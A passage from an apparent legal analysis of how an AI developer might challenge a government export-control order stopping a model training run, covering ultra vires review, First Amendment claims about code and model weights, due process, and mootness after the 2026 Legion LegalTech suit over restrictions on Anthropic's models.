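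A developer challenging a training order would argue much as Henderson did, that Congress passed a law about foreign dangers and officials are using it against a domestic company. Henderson's argument lost by two votes to one. But the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and a judge may reasonably give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator of private research.

In August, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result under a narrower procurement statute, whose definition requires an "adversary". The Washington ruling is not final either. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October 2026, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

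### Source code, weights and speech

A free speech claim would avoid many of these difficulties, because section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims and the ultra vires test does not apply to them. The developer would have to show that the First Amendment protects training a model. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting source code online.

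Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 in his favor in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It held that the export licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they let officials stop speech before anyone heard it, and that they gave officials too much discretion with too little supervision by judges. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding on any court, though lawyers still quote it. The government relaxed its rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

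*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website for his students. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. But code also makes computers do things, so the court said the government may regulate it if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not strike down the export rules but sent the case back because they had changed in the meantime.

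This reasoning is harder to apply to model weights. A programmer can read source code and learn what its author was thinking, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that developers have no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The best reply is probably that researchers share weights as scientific results and learn a great deal by examining them, even if they need software to do it.

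IEEPA protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from most sanctions, and the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models raised the related question of whether a running model qualifies. According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably do. However, this protection is in IEEPA, not ECRA, and it would be easier to claim for answers that people read than for the model weights that produce them.

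### Training before there is anything to publish

A judge would have no answers to read from an unfinished model. The government would describe the training run as industrial activity, in which engineers use electricity and chips to build a machine, and would argue that the order regulates what the machine can do.

The developer has a serious reply in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court said that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. A government could not defend a ban on writing a novel by arguing that the novel did not exist yet. The developer could add that training involves choices about values. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit recorded that Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution so that it follows "a set of normative principles".

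But this reply works only if the finished model is speech. A novel plainly is, but a judge may be much less sure about a model that writes poems, runs laboratory software and finds flaws in computer networks. Early training is harder to protect than a finished model because nobody can yet observe the model's uses. A company that planned to keep the model for internal research would have an even weaker claim, because it could not point to an audience.

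If a court did accept that training is speech, though, section 4821 would weaken the government's case. A system for licensing speech generally needs quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, and the *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked these safeguards. BIS would also have to defend its evidence, which it could largely avoid doing in an ultra vires case.

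The government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping foreign terrorist groups even when the help was teaching them peaceful skills. The Court deferred heavily to the government's judgement about the danger. But it said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations, so the case is a poor precedent for restricting a training run with no foreign recipient.

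### A chance to answer the evidence

A challenger may have a better chance of success with a more modest claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the same appeals court in Washington considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although Congress had barred courts from reviewing the order itself, the court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

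A developer could argue that it has at least as strong an interest in its own chips and its partly trained model. BIS would have trouble defending a letter that gave no reasons and no opportunity to reply. But it could fix the problem by disclosing some evidence, letting the company respond and issuing the same order again. In the supply chain case, Anthropic's due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and given the company a fair chance to contest it.

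### Legion LegalTech and the problem of timing

A court nearly had to consider the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the letter covered them directly.

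Legion asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the government had exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and that it sought a preliminary injunction to suspend the order while the case continued. In its complaint, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

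Parts of Legion's case looked weak, because section 4821 would probably have defeated the APA claim, as it did for Changji, and the letter relied on ECRA, not IEEPA. Legion's argument that using a model over the internet is not an export would have had a better chance, but Legion would still have had to show a clear violation of the statute.

No judge ruled on these questions. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a lawsuit to cancel an order usually becomes moot once the government withdraws it.

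The letter lasted 18 days. In the supply chain case, the court took 28 days to deny the emergency motion Anthropic filed on 11 March. The full decision came in September, even though the schedule was expedited. Changji waited two years after its listing for an appeal court's ruling. BIS could therefore halt a training run for a few weeks, obtain the safety commitments it wanted and withdraw its letter before any judge ruled on the agency's power.

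Courts can continue such a case if the dispute is too short to finish in time and the same company is likely to face the same treatment again. They are also suspicious when a defendant stops the challenged conduct only because someone has sued. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from its No Fly List and said it did not expect to put him back, but the Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not ruled out listing him again for the same conduct. A developer could make a similar argument by quoting Kessler's July warning to companies that do not cooperate. However, a company that has just got its model back has little reason to keep fighting the agency that licenses its exports.

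Emergency relief would be hard to get even while the order was in force. When the appeals court denied Anthropic's motion in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a conflict. A judge might weigh a delayed training run the same way, especially if the government warned that the model could help someone start an epidemic.

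The developer could avoid most of these obstacles by ignoring the letter. If prosecutors charged it with a crime, it could argue that BIS had no power to issue the order, and the case would not become moot even if BIS withdrew the letter. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a prosecution under the older export law, the Ninth Circuit accepted that, despite the limits on judicial review, courts can consider whether Commerce exceeded its delegated authority. Judges also tend to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the engineers and executives would risk up to 20 years in prison on an untested reading of the Act, and few companies would ask that of their staff just to start a training run a few months earlier.
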